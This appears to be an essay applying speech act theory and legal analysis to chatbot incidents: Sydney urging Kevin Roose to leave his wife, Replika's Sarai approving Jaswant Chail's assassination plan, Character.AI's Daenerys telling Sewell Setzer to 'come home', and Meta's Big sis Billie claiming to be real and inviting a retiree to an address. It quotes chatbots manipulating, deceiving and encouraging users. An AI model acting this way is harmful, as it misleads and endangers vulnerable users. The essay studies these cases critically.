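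### What Roose's reaction could change

Perhaps the hearer can supply what the speaker lacks. The philosopher Quill Kukla argued in 2014 that uptake, the way hearers take a speaker's words, can change which act the speaker performs. In Kukla's example, Celia manages a factory where nearly all the workers are men. She has the authority to give orders and does so in the usual words, but the men treat them as requests, which they may grant or refuse. On Kukla's view, their uptake makes her words requests, so the men are doing more than misunderstanding her.

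Roose's own uptake was mixed. He answered that he was happily married, which gave a reason for refusing, as if someone had asked him for something. But he also asked why the chatbot believed it had romantic feelings, treating its words as the behaviour of a machine he was examining. Another user might have read the same words as a request and prepared to leave home. If uptake were enough to make the words a request, that user would really have been asked to come, and Roose perhaps would not.

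This means the user with the suitcase can't be wrong about whether anyone has asked for him, yet that is exactly what he is wrong about. Kukla's example doesn't require this conclusion. Celia is directing her workers, and their uptake turns one kind of directive into a weaker one. Creating a directive where nobody was directing anyone would be a much larger step. Cousens raises a further difficulty in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*. Philosophers who require uptake, including Kukla in work with Mark Lance, typically explain it as recognition of the speaker's intention, so if Sydney had no intention, Roose had nothing to recognise.

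### Who answers for the urging?

People who assert something are expected to defend it, explain it, avoid contradicting it and withdraw it if it proves false. Williams and Bayne think that advanced chatbots do this impressively well, and Sydney did defend its claims about Roose's marriage. But someone who urges a man to leave his wife for her also takes on a duty to be with him if he does, and Sydney had no way to meet it.

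Williams and Bayne report a related requirement from Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, that a speaker can assert something only if others can sanction it for breaking the rules of assertion. Sanctioning requires that hearers keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to their doing so, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when its reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. The thermometer responds to its reputation, but a bad reputation does it no harm, so it still doesn't assert anything. They think current chatbots fail the requirement in the same way, because there is little reason to believe that chatbots are conscious or care about anything.

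Much the same argument applies to requests. A person who keeps making outrageous demands loses the goodwill of friends and suffers for it. Users can lose patience with a chatbot, and training can make it responsive to their ratings, but there is no sign that Sydney was worse off when Roose stopped trusting it, though Microsoft got the bad publicity.

Philip Nickel's proxy account places the final responsibility for a machine's speech with people or companies, or with nobody at all. In his example, which Williams and Bayne retell, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for flour. She speaks, but he is the one asking. The account would suit a company that instructed its companion characters to ask users to renew their subscriptions, but it doesn't suit Sydney, because Microsoft is the only plausible candidate for the father's role and it had not instructed the chatbot to ask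 a user to leave his wife.

Mitchell Green and Jan Michel describe a police department that endorses in advance any fine its AI system issues. Microsoft had not endorsed Bing's replies in this way. Butlin and Viebahn raise another problem for proxies. Someone who only reads out another person's script performs no speech act of their own, whereas a proxy who chooses the words does perform one, but then needs the capacities that the proxy account was supposed to do without. Sydney chose its words freely and wrote about its own wishes, not Microsoft's.

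Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that proxy accounts cannot identify who is answerable for what a chatbot says. Assertions, promises and orders always create commitments and entitlements between a speaker and a hearer. If a friend urges you to leave your wife and you do, you can say "You told me to", and your friend owes you an answer. When a chatbot does the urging, Löhr argues, the chatbot itself looks like the best candidate to owe that answer. We must then either accept that chatbots don't speak at all or broaden our idea of responsibility.

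In the case of Sydney's urging, denying that the chatbot asked for anything seems to have fewer drawbacks than accepting that it did. A valid order places the hearer under an obligation, so it matters a great deal whether one exists. A request leaves him free to refuse, and Roose is no worse off if we say that nobody made one. He could still complain to Microsoft about what its product did, because that complaint concerns the company's care in releasing a chatbot and doesn't depend on whether the chatbot performed a speech act.

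### What the words were for

Butlin and Viebahn also argue that a model's outputs can have a function. A model trained only to predict text may have the function of producing likely sentences, but one that developers have trained to be accurate can acquire the function of producing true ones. A directive would need the function of getting people to do things, which means the system would have to produce such sentences because they have that effect.

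Microsoft's April document lists what Bing was for: finding and summarising search results, helping users refine their research, and helping them write things like poems, jokes and stories. Of these, Sydney's urging is closest to a story, in which a plea is something for readers to imagine.

Training can also give outputs a function that nobody specified. Stone and Stojnić discuss the writer Amanda Guinzburg, who asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised essays it had not retrieved and offered to write the accompanying letter, though she hadn't asked for help with writing. They suggest that the chatbot seems designed to keep her talking. If developers reward replies that prolong conversations, an invitation to continue may exist because it keeps people talking. By this criterion, the invitation would be a genuine bid for the user's time, even if the program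 wanted nothing.

There is no comparable evidence about Sydney, and Microsoft reacted by cutting conversations short. Even if Bing's training had favoured long chats, this would support only a request to stay in the chat, because a divorce would have served no purpose for Microsoft. The function criterion still has a practical advantage over the others, because investigators can examine instructions, training data and business records without first deciding whether a model can want anything.

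### Fictional requests and half-formed ones

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, denies that a chatbot's sentences literally mean anything. He argues from three common theories of meaning, which respectively require the right causal or social connections between words and things, a speaker with communicative intentions, and a speaker who follows conventions and so could do otherwise. Mallory holds that chatbots meet none of these requirements. People still learn things from chatbots, and he explains this with Walton's theory of make-believe, treating the chatbot as a fictional character whose words mean something within the game.

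Mallory's main example is the secretary of Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. She had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum called such reactions delusional. Mallory finds it more plausible that she was imagining a conversation while knowing that ELIZA was only a program. On this account, Sydney's plea to Roose was a request within a fiction, like Juliet's requests. Mallory accepts that some users really are deluded, and the case of Meta's Big sis Billie will show what can happen when a user doesn't know that the conversation is make-believe.

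Stone and Stojnić deny that words need a speaker's intentions to have meaning. If someone means to say that cats belong to the family *Felidae* but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue, the sentence is meaningful but false, because "rats" still means rats. Likewise, we can read a chess program's output as chess moves even though the program isn't intentionally following the rules. A chatbot's words come from human writing and follow the conventions of the language, which Stone and Stojnić consider enough to give them meaning.

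One of their examples is a directive. A doctor means to remind a child about a test at school, but sends the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a nurse by mistake. The nurse tests a patient and can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. The message had the meaning of an instruction, even though the doctor never meant to instruct the nurse.

This is a strong reply to Mallory on meaning. Sydney's remark that Roose and his wife didn't love each other was false if they did, and it could hardly be false if it meant nothing. But Stone and Stojnić explicitly leave open whether a chatbot itself means what its sentences mean. Mallory could therefore concede that the words have meaning and still say that the asking is make-believe. The nurse's case also doesn't show that Sydney instructed anybody. The nurse was right to act because doctors have authority over such tests and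 must answer for the messages they send, but nobody with comparable authority was answerable for Sydney's message.

Williams and Bayne object to Mallory for a different reason. Mallory sees no deep difference between chatbots and calculators as speakers, only that chatbots make better props. Williams and Bayne believe there is a deep difference, and they compare chatbots to toddlers. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day is not clearly asserting anything, since she has only some of the abilities assertion requires and has those imperfectly. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion and hold that chatbots are capable of it too.

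Williams and Bayne mention in passing that a toddler who says "book!" is asking for someone to read to her. They don't claim that chatbots and toddlers have the same abilities, but the differences matter more for requests than for assertions, so the comparison is less useful for deciding whether Sydney's urging was a proto-request. The toddler may have poor grammar and a poor grasp of other minds, but nobody doubts that she wants the book, and she will probably settle down once somebody reads it. Chatbots are fluent, give reasons and deal with objections, but there is little evidence that they want anything from the hearer.

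Cousens considers an email that contains a promise, an order or a job offer, where the reader can't tell whether a person wrote it. If only people can perform such acts, the reader can no longer safely treat any email as a promise, an order or an offer. If programs can perform them too, speech act theory has to stop requiring an intention. Cousens prefers to drop that requirement, and explains the force of an utterance by what it contributes to the "conversational score", the philosopher David Lewis's term for a running record of where a conversation stands.

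By this test, Sydney did urge Roose. Once "You need to be with me" was on the record, he could agree, decline or dodge, and he both declined and dodged without having to settle what was going on inside the model. The account applies to requests as easily as to assertions. However, role-play has a conversational score too. A player can decline a queen's invitation within a game, and the invitation is then on the game's record. Roose had opened with a hypothetical, and neither he nor the chatbot had clearly ended it. The conversational score therefore shows that someone was urging Roose, but not whether the conversation was still play.

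### How a plea works without a request

The intention and commitment tests count against a real request, and so does the function test as far as anyone knows. Uptake alone can't make Sydney's words a real request, but they still kept Roose awake. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) classes the harms that a system's words cause as perlocutionary effects, which can be immediate or delayed. The paper is about stereotyping and similar harms. It treats outputs as genuine illocutionary acts, which several of the philosophers above would dispute, but the effects don't depend on whether the outputs are such acts.

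Sydney's words had their ordinary meaning, and a fluent reader understands such words automatically. Many of them were claims about Roose's own life, and being told that you are unhappily married may make you think about it even if the source has no way of knowing. The chatbot also described a need that only he could meet. A character in a novel can invite sympathy in the same way, but the novel's reader has no one to disappoint. And the chatbot repeated its plea after every refusal, so he had to keep refusing.

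Knowing how chatbots work is only a partial defence. Bing repeatedly insulted Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, and compared him to Hitler and Stalin. He told NPR that he was deeply unsettled even though he could explain to himself how the program worked. O'Brien and Roose were professionals testing a product, and they reported distress but no wish to obey. Shanahan and colleagues worry more about naive or vulnerable users who come to believe that the chatbot has human feelings. A lonelier man would have found it harder to answer Sydney than Roose, who could say that he was happily married.

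## Replika's Sarai and Character.AI's Daenerys: replies in character to a user's real plan

Sydney pressed an idea on Roose that he had not raised and did not want. In two other cases, the user told a companion character about his own plan, and it replied in character. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, told a companion on the app Replika that he meant to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and it approved of his plan. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, asked a Character.AI character what it would say if he could come home to it right now. It asked him to come, and he died by suicide moments later.

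### What Chail told Sarai

Police arrested Chail on Christmas Day 2021 in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. He pleaded guilty to three offences, one under the Treason Act 1842, and the judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence before sentencing him.

*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) gives the dates of the main exchanges. Chail joined Replika on 2 December and created a companion called Sarai. Three days later he told it that he was an assassin and asked if it still loved him. In its reply, which the prosecutor read out in court, Sarai said that it was impressed and that he was different from the others, Gizmodo reports. On 17 December he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. Sarai replied "That's very wise", according to The New Daily (2023), and added that it knew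 he was very well trained. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and Sarai reassured him that this would be all right.

Other replies instead encouraged Chail to live. When he said on 11 December that he would probably die, Sarai wrote that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve, he said he would die the next day. Sarai answered that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

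This makes no sense as advice, since Chail expected the guards to kill him if he went ahead, but it is coherent as dialogue. A devoted lover in an adventure story admires the hero's mission and can't bear to lose him. A model that continues the story in a likely way, as Shanahan and colleagues describe, will write both sentiments without reconciling them.

### Approving a plan and asking for it

Chail told a psychiatrist that he thought of Sarai and three male figures he had seen for years as angels. He said they had never told him to assassinate the Queen, "just encouraged him". Speech act theory supports the distinction between telling and encouraging. Under Searle's conditions, a request requires some doubt about whether the hearer would do the thing anyway, so there is little left to request once a man has announced his mission. Approval judges a plan that he already has, which makes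 "That's very wise" closer to a false statement than to a request.

| Act | What the speaker does | Sarai's replies to Chail |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Tries to get the hearer to do something | None reported that asked for the attack |
| Approval | Judges well of something the hearer already intends | Called his purpose wise |
| Permission or reassurance | Removes a restriction or a doubt | Told him that going earlier would be all right |
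| Dissuasion | Tries to get the hearer not to do something | Told him that his purpose was to live |

Approval can still have as much effect as a request. Someone who has decided to act but has doubts needs only reassurance. On 13 December Chail asked Sarai if it thought he was mad, delusional or insecure, and it said it didn't. He wrote in his journal that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai, so nobody else knew enough to object. A friend who heard the same things might have argued with him or called the police. He also wrote that Sarai had told him his target would be at a castle, which goes beyond approval. However, he had searched online for the royal family's Christmas at Sandringham months before he had the companion.

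The reply about living may have had the most effect. Chail told the police two months later that he was hiding in the castle grounds, in a perfect position, when he remembered it, realised that his purpose wasn't to kill anyone, and walked out to give himself up. A suspect has good reason to say this, but Hilliard accepted it. If it is true, Chail took the reply as seriously as he had taken the approval, and two weeks after the model wrote it in character, it helped persuade him to stop.

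### What the court made of the chatbot

Sarai can't have given Chail the idea of killing the Queen. Hilliard found that Chail had it earlier in 2021, and that some of his applications for military and police jobs that spring were attempts to get close to the royal family. Chail bought the crossbow on 9 November, more than three weeks before he joined Replika.

The psychiatrists saw the chatbot as a secondary influence. Dr Brown, who was treating Chail, thought that Chail would have been particularly vulnerable to its encouragement because he was lonely, depressed and suicidal. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, disagreed with Brown about whether Chail was psychotic, but also thought the chatbot's supportive programming may have reinforced Chail's intentions.

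Their wider disagreement was partly about whether Chail could tell the fiction from reality. Blackwood thought Chail never truly believed in the four figures, could summon them at will to ease his loneliness, and knew he was talking to an AI. On this account, Chail was much like Walton's player in a game of make-believe. Dr Hafferty, who had also treated him, believed that Chail had lost contact with reality and took Sarai to be real for months after his arrest.

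One exchange supports both views. On 18 December Chail wrote that Sarai loved him only because of its programming, and asked how much of it was a lie. Sarai clearly broke character, answering that it was an AI, "a robot through and through". The next day it told him their love was real. Chail's question suggests he could still recognise the fiction, but Hilliard saw merit in Hafferty's point that Chail did not accept the answer and still expected to be with Sarai after death. The judge concluded that by Christmas Chail was psychotic and had a delusional belief that he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot.

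Hilliard sentenced Chail to nine years' custody, to begin in Broadmoor, a secure hospital. He reduced each part of the sentence because of Chail's mental disorder but made no separate reduction for the chatbot's encouragement. He called Chail's responsibility "still significant", because Chail had formed the plan before he became ill.

### "Come home"

Setzer's mother, the lawyer Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google. Most of the public evidence about Setzer comes from her side, and no court tested it at a trial. She first made her allegations in October 2024, in *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship*, and later amended them. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, quotes several exchanges from the amended complaint, whose allegations the judge had to take as true at that stage.

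Setzer began using Character.AI in April 2023 and talked mostly with characters based on *Game of Thrones*, above all Daenerys Targaryen. He used invented personas, including one called Daenero. His parents noticed that he was withdrawing, and a therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. In late February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and wrote to Daenerys, promising to come home to her. The character called him Daenero and asked him to come home as soon as possible. When he asked what it would say if he could come home right now, it replied "please do".

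Daenerys's two messages are requests in form, unlike anything Sarai is reported to have written about the attack. The earlier one was an imperative with "please" in front of it. The last reply was also partly permission, since Setzer had just raised the possibility himself. "Please do" refers back to his question, so what it asked for depends on what "come home" meant.

Two different acts could have fulfilled this request. In the story, a king was away from his queen, and Setzer could have complied by typing that Daenero had walked through the door. The scene would then have continued. But to Setzer, coming home seems to have meant dying to be with her. The wording fits both meanings, so neither the character nor the boy had to change it to move from one to the other.

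The ambiguity is worse here than in "I want you here with me tonight". A user who takes that sentence literally can look for an address, fail to find one, and perhaps begin to doubt that the meeting is possible. Daenerys's home is fictional, so a real person could only try to reach it through some idea of leaving this world for another, and Setzer had one. In an earlier exchange he called this world cruel and wrote that he would keep living and trying to get back to her. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a summary by lawyers for his parents, alleges that the system repeatedly steered their conversations back to suicide and to "shifting" between dimensions.

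A person who knew all this and still answered "please do" would have been appallingly reckless. It is unclear whether the model had those messages in its input when it wrote the reply, and a queen begging her king to hurry home is a stock scene. By the intention test applied to Sydney, there is no good evidence that anything in the system intended to ask the boy to die. He could still read its words as a request to do what he already had in mind.

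### The character had also told him not to

Daenerys had opposed self-harm before. TRT World reports that when Setzer said he wanted to be free, the character told him not to talk like that and wrote that it would not let him hurt himself or leave. It added that it would die if it lost him. He replied that perhaps they could die together and be free together.

The chatbot gave this discouragement in character, on the grounds that Daenerys would suffer. Such a reason may work for a while, but it also confirms that being with her matters most, and a user who sees death as a way to be with her can turn it into a reason to die, as Setzer did in his answer. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that the chatbot never told Setzer it wasn't human or that he should talk to a human who could help. Her complaint also alleges that in a 2023 conversation a chatbot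 ignored his repeated statements that he wanted to die and turned the exchange sexual. If so, the discouragement was also inconsistent.

The system may have reacted to open talk of self-harm but missed it in the more innocent words "come home". A test that Garcia's side ran in June 2024 is some evidence against this. A tester posing as a minor wrote of not wanting to be here anymore. The character replied that something bad might happen and that it was too dangerous, then told the tester to come to its reality. Garcia's lawyers take this to show that the system recognised the danger. But a story about crossing between worlds would have its own dangers, and a nervous character would mention them. The test does show that a character can warn against something within the fiction and then immediately invite the user to do it.

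Character.AI displayed a notice in small type that read, "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" The notice was outside the story, where the model couldn't write. Garcia said it was hard to see and that the characters contradicted it. In another test by her side, a character called Mental Health Helper told a supposed 13-year-old that it was a real person and not a bot.

The wording is also weak because "made up" is a warning about statements, such as that Daenerys has a castle or that a character is a doctor. How a user should apply it to a request is less obvious. Setzer could have accepted that every word was invented and still have wanted to go where Daenerys was. Garcia has said that she is not allowed to read his last messages because the company claims them as trade secrets, so there may be more to learn about how he understood them.

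### Is a character's reply protected speech?

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech in the United States, barred all of Garcia's claims. The court ruled on 21 May 2025 and addressed this argument in two steps.

The judge first let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. A party normally can't assert other people's rights, but courts have made exceptions for sellers. For example, a beer vendor was able to challenge a law that barred young men, but not young women, from buying its beer. The judge noted that a chatbot has no such rights of its own because it isn't a person.

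The company then had to show that the characters' output was speech, but it did not persuade the judge. The defendants had compared the characters to computer-controlled figures in video games, which the Supreme Court has protected. The judge replied that a resemblance wasn't enough and that the defendants had to explain what made the two alike. Games are protected because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, and the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model do the same.

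The judge drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in a social media case. Barrett reasoned that an algorithm people write to remove posts supporting a certain view carries out their expressive choice, but that if they leave the decision to an AI system, it is less clear that any human being has chosen to express anything. Character.AI's output looked more like the AI system's decisions, so the court was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage".

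Those last words limit the ruling, and the two sides have read it differently. Tech Justice Law says the judge concluded that chatbot outputs lack the human intent that speech requires, which is more than the judge decided. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman stresses the qualifier. He adds that if the company claims to be neither the listener nor the publisher, it is hard to say what its own role under the First Amendment is. The free-speech group FIRE asked for an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), arguing that assembling words into intelligible messages is the essence of speech, whatever technology does the assembling.

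FIRE's position is close to Stone and Stojnić's view that a chatbot's words can be meaningful even if no one intends anything by them. But a court could protect the replies for the sake of the people who read them without deciding that a character ever asked for anything.

The judge also distinguished the app's content from its design, and let the product liability claims go forward as far as they concerned design. Courts don't usually treat ideas and words as products, so product liability fits badly with complaints about what Daenerys wrote. It fits better with complaints that the app didn't check ages, gave characters human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent content. Garcia could therefore pursue the company without first proving that "please do" was a request.

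### The settlement and the changes for minors

Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google before any jury heard the case, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026 reported in Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or, for good cause, reopen the case. The companies also agreed to settle related suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The settlement left open whether a character's replies are speech and whether the company was at fault.

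App stores listed Character.AI as suitable for children of 12 until around July 2024, when the rating rose to 17. This was after Setzer's death but before the lawsuit. The company added safety features for teenagers, including parental controls, and later barred under-18s from open-ended chat. That ban would have kept Setzer out, but it doesn't change how a character answers an adult, such as Chail, who brings it a real plan.

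### Novels, games and chatbots

Voinea and colleagues, who describe chatbots as props, open their paper with the cases of Chail, Setzer and a Belgian man who died after talking with a chatbot. They ask who is morally responsible when fiction leads to harm. They start from the modest premise that people are responsible for harm from what they make if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen it and taken steps against it.

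They compare three kinds of fiction by how much the maker controls, whether the work changes, how active the audience is, and whether the work ends.

| | Novel | Video game | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's control | Complete until publication, then almost none | Large at first, with later updates | Partial over each reply, but lasting |
| Content | Fixed | Partly fixed | Changes with every message |
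| Audience | Reads and interprets | Acts within set rules | Helps to create the story |
| Experience | Stops when the book does | Usually has clear exits | Available at any hour |

After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, there were reports of more suicides among young men. Goethe couldn't see which readers were in distress or change the copies they held. Voinea and colleagues argue that chatbot companies bear more responsibility than he did, even though they don't write the particular lines, because they can monitor conversations and revise their products at any time. Replika, for example, cut back erotic role-play when its companions were sexually harassing users. A company may not know which user will come to harm, but it can foresee that some will form intense attachments.

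The design of companion apps strengthens their case. Companions remember past conversations, tell users they were missed, and appear in a window that looks like any messaging app. Their messages sit on the same phone as a sister's, without the covers and chapters that set a novel apart from real life. Voinea and colleagues call this "leaky" fiction and think companies choose it for commercial reasons. They conclude that if grave harms keep recurring despite serious precautions, a company may have to withdraw the product.

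The argument works better for some messages than for others. On 5 December, Chail's "I'm an assassin" could have been the opening of a game, since he did have a *Star Wars* persona, but by 17 December he had named a real and very famous target. In Setzer's case, the open statements came first, and the final exchange contained nothing that a search for dangerous words would catch. A company that checked messages one by one could miss that exchange, but one that kept track of what the user had disclosed would have had a fair chance of noticing it. Voinea and colleagues admit that monitoring tools handle idiom and context badly, but say little about the privacy that users would lose to better tools.

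John McGinnis, a law professor quoted by JURIST, objects to strict liability for AI, under which a company pays for harm even if it took every care. He fears that it would discourage systems that do more good than harm. Garcia claimed both strict liability and negligence. The test that Voinea and colleagues propose is closer to negligence because it requires only reasonable steps, so McGinnis's objection mostly doesn't apply to it.

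### The user as author

Companies could also answer that users write these stories themselves, and that a writing tool is not to blame for what its user writes. Chail created Sarai, told it about the mission and asked for its opinion. Setzer chose Daenerys, chose to be Daenero, and gave "come home" the meaning that mattered. Garcia quotes Character.AI co-founder Noam Shazeer as saying that he wanted to let people use the technology however they want. Voinea and colleagues themselves call users co-creators.

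Garcia's lawyers tried to show that users have much less control than this suggests. One tester built a character from the television series *Yellowstone* who was instructed never to kiss anyone, and within a few exchanges she kissed him. Another character, who was supposed to refuse to tell stories, told one as soon as the tester asked. A third, Clean Talker, was never supposed to swear but supplied a list of swear words. In a new chat it was more reluctant but still supplied some. Garcia argues from these tests that customisation has only a superficial effect and that the company's training determines the rest of a character's behaviour.

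These were a few tests lasting about two hours, run by people who wanted the app to fail. They are still a problem for the authorship defence, because an author whose character does what the author has expressly forbidden doesn't fully control the text. Many of the platform's characters were also created by other users, who will never see what those characters say in a stranger's chat.

The defence is right that the plans came from the users, but it is much weaker on the replies. Sarai wrote "That's very wise" to Chail, who wanted somebody else's opinion and could not have got it by writing the reply himself. Setzer was likewise looking for someone else's answer when he put his question to Daenerys. Co-authors can share responsibility without either excusing the other, and how much falls on the user depends on who he is. Hilliard held Chail, who was 19 and mentally ill, substantially responsible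 for a plan he had formed before he fell ill. It is much harder to argue that Setzer, a boy of 14 in despair, should have known where the fiction ended.

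## Meta's Big sis Billie, 2025: an invitation to a user who did not know it was fiction

Chail and Setzer had each chosen a character to talk to and invented personas for themselves, but Thongbue Wongbandue had done neither. He was a 76-year-old retired chef in Piscataway, New Jersey. In March 2025, he packed a bag to visit a Meta chatbot that he believed was a woman in New York. The chatbot had sent him its supposed address over Facebook Messenger. He fell on his way to the train and died three days later.

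Horwitz (2025) reported the story for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using interviews with the family and the chat transcript they shared. Wongbandue, known to friends as Bue, had a stroke in 2017 and never recovered the concentration he needed for kitchen work. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost walking in his own neighbourhood. His wife Linda had booked a dementia screening, but the first free appointment was three months away.

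### An invitation in a thousand words

Meta created Big sis Billie itself, though users create most of the chatbots on its platforms. In 2023 it launched Billie, an "older sister" with the face of the model Kendall Jenner, as one of 28 AI characters. It deleted the characters within a year but kept a variant of Billie, called Big sis Billie, on Messenger with a stylised picture of a different woman.

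Bue's first message was the single letter "T", apparently a typing slip. The chatbot replied and was soon flirting. The transcript runs to about a thousand words, and Horwitz found no point where Bue asked for romantic role-play. Bue addressed Billie as his sister, said she should visit him in the United States, and conveyed that he had had a stroke and was confused. When he wrote that he wouldn't die before he met her, the chatbot said it had more than sisterly feelings for him. He answered that they should wait and meet first. It asked whether it should come to New Jersey that weekend. He suggested going to her instead, and it replied that it was only a 20-minute drive away and could leave the door unlocked.

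Bue asked if the chatbot was kidding him and then, repeatedly, if it was real. It wrote "I'm REAL" and said it was sitting there blushing because of him. When he asked where it lived, it gave him a street address, an apartment number and a door code, and asked whether to expect a kiss.

On 25 March Linda saw him packing and feared someone was luring him to the city to rob him. By the family's account, she put their daughter Julie on the phone to him, took him on an errand and finally hid his phone. Their son called the police, who told Linda that they couldn't stop him from leaving but could persuade him to carry a tracking device. At 8.45 pm he set off for the station at a jog, pulling a roller bag. About half an hour later he fell near a car park, injuring his head and neck. The family opened Messenger the next day and discovered that Big sis Billie had invited him.

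Meta declined to comment on his death or to explain why it let chatbots tell users they were real people. It said only that Big sis Billie was not Kendall Jenner and did not purport to be.

### What he could see on the screen

A notice at the top of the chat said that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate or inappropriate, but the chatbot's first few messages pushed the notice off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed in view in small type under Billie's name, as did a blue check mark beside her picture. Meta uses the check mark to signal that a profile is authentic.

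Bue had an AI label in front of him throughout, but it could help him only if he understood what "AI" meant. When the family looked at his phone, Julie saw at once that Billie was an AI. Linda, a retired nurse, had to ask what that was. The label probably meant no more to her husband, who could easily have read the check mark next to it as proof that Billie was a real person. The fuller notice stood outside the character's own messages, as a good exit signal should. But it was gone by the time he wanted to know whether Billie was real, and he got his answer from the character.

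Julie thinks he would probably have been put off if the chatbot hadn't claimed to be real. Nobody can check this, and he brushed aside everything his family said that day. But he had asked the chatbot more than once whether it was real, which suggests that its answer mattered to him.

### What Meta's rules allowed

Meta's staff and contractors used an internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which defined acceptable behaviour for its chatbots. It permitted romantic role-play with adults and, within limits, with children. According to Horwitz, it did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users. It also did not require chatbots to be accurate, and one example allowed a chatbot to tell someone that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer by poking the stomach with healing crystals.

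Meta spokesman Andy Stone confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it in August 2025, the company removed the passages that allowed romantic role-play with children, which Stone called erroneous, and said it was revising the standards. At that point it had not changed the provisions on false information or on romance with adults. Four months after Bue's death, Meta's characters were still telling a Reuters reporter that they were real and suggesting meetings. Big sis Billie proposed a date at a real rooftop bar near Penn Station.

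Meta's rules let its romantic characters claim to be real and suggest meetings, but there is no evidence that anyone at the company wanted them to send people to invented apartments. Current and former employees told Reuters that the rules reflected an emphasis on engagement, and two said that Mark Zuckerberg had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Livia Garofalo, of the research institute Data & Society, told Tech Policy Press that the death was avoidable and predictable. Meta couldn't have predicted the particular accident, but it could easily have foreseen that somebody would eventually try to meet one of these characters.

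### The conditions for a request, one by one

Searle's first condition is that the content is a future act by the hearer. Here the act was coming to the apartment, and the chatbot spelled it out. Although going to New York was Bue's own idea, the chatbot invited him rather than merely giving him permission. It had already pressed for a meeting that weekend, and it then supplied the address, the code and the prospect of a kiss.

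The hearer must also be able to do the act. Nobody could have visited Billie, but Bue could travel to New York and look for her door, which is what accepting the invitation required. The address, "123 Main Street, Apartment 404 NYC", was specific enough to aim for, unlike the home to which Daenerys called Setzer. A more sceptical reader might have doubted it, because 123 Main Street is a stock address on American sample forms and 404 is the error code for a web page that doesn't exist, but Bue took it to be a real place. It was less certain that he could make the trip safely, because he had had a stroke, which he had told the chatbot about.

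An utterance is a request only if it isn't obvious that the hearer would do the act anyway. Chail already had his crossbow when he started talking to his companion, but Bue didn't know where Billie lived, and wasn't sure she existed, until the chatbot told him she was real and where to find her.

As with Sydney, nobody has good evidence that anything in the chatbot's system wanted the user's company. But for Searle, wanting the act is only a condition of sincerity, so a request made without that desire is insincere but still a request.

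The last condition is that the utterance counts as an attempt to get the hearer to act. Pretence normally keeps this condition from being met, because players in a shared story understand that one character is inviting another. Nothing in Billie's messages limited the invitation to a story. They contained no invented kingdom and no persona for Bue to play, and when he asked whether it was a joke, the chatbot told him it wasn't. Cousens uses the conversational score to explain the force of an utterance, and on that score there was an invitation, which could hardly belong to a game that Bue had never joined. If a request requires an intention, this was not a request, but Bue had no way to check the speaker's intentions, and everything he could see looked like an invitation.

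As far as the transcript shows, Bue never understood the conversation as fiction, so this was also not a case of frame decay, in which a user loses track of a fiction over time.

### Do users play make-believe?

This case is awkward for fictionalism about users, the view that people who talk to AI companions are playing make-believe. Voinea and colleagues hold a version of this view and name the philosophers Krueger and Roberts among its other defenders. Mallory's fictionalism, discussed earlier in connection with Sydney, is mainly about what a chatbot's words mean.

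Krueger and Roberts (2024) start from people who talk to chatbots that imitate a dead relative. These users know the relative is dead, but they set this aside for a while and take comfort in an imagined conversation. They may do this deliberately, thinking "for now, I will pretend". Krueger and Roberts consider it just as likely that they pretend through their actions, by addressing someone they know isn't there and treating the text on the screen as a person's words, without explicitly thinking about it.

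Krueger and Roberts then ask what users imagine a chatbot is doing when they aren't looking at it. A film shows only some scenes from Mary Poppins's life, but viewers imagine one woman who carries on between them, and fans of a sitcom may wonder how its characters are getting on this week. Krueger and Roberts propose that people invest more emotion in a chatbot the more they imagine it has a continuing life of this kind. In the chat, Big sis Billie had such a life, in which she sat blushing in an apartment across the river.

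The theory therefore explains well why such lines are moving, but it explains less well what sets Bue apart. If make-believe can simply mean acting as if something were true, then a man who packs a bag for Billie is also engaged in make-believe. The griever's behaviour is pretence because she knows the truth, and the theory assumes that knowledge. Krueger and Roberts also think that a chatbot succeeds when users take part fluently and without reflection, which is when they are least likely to stop and check.

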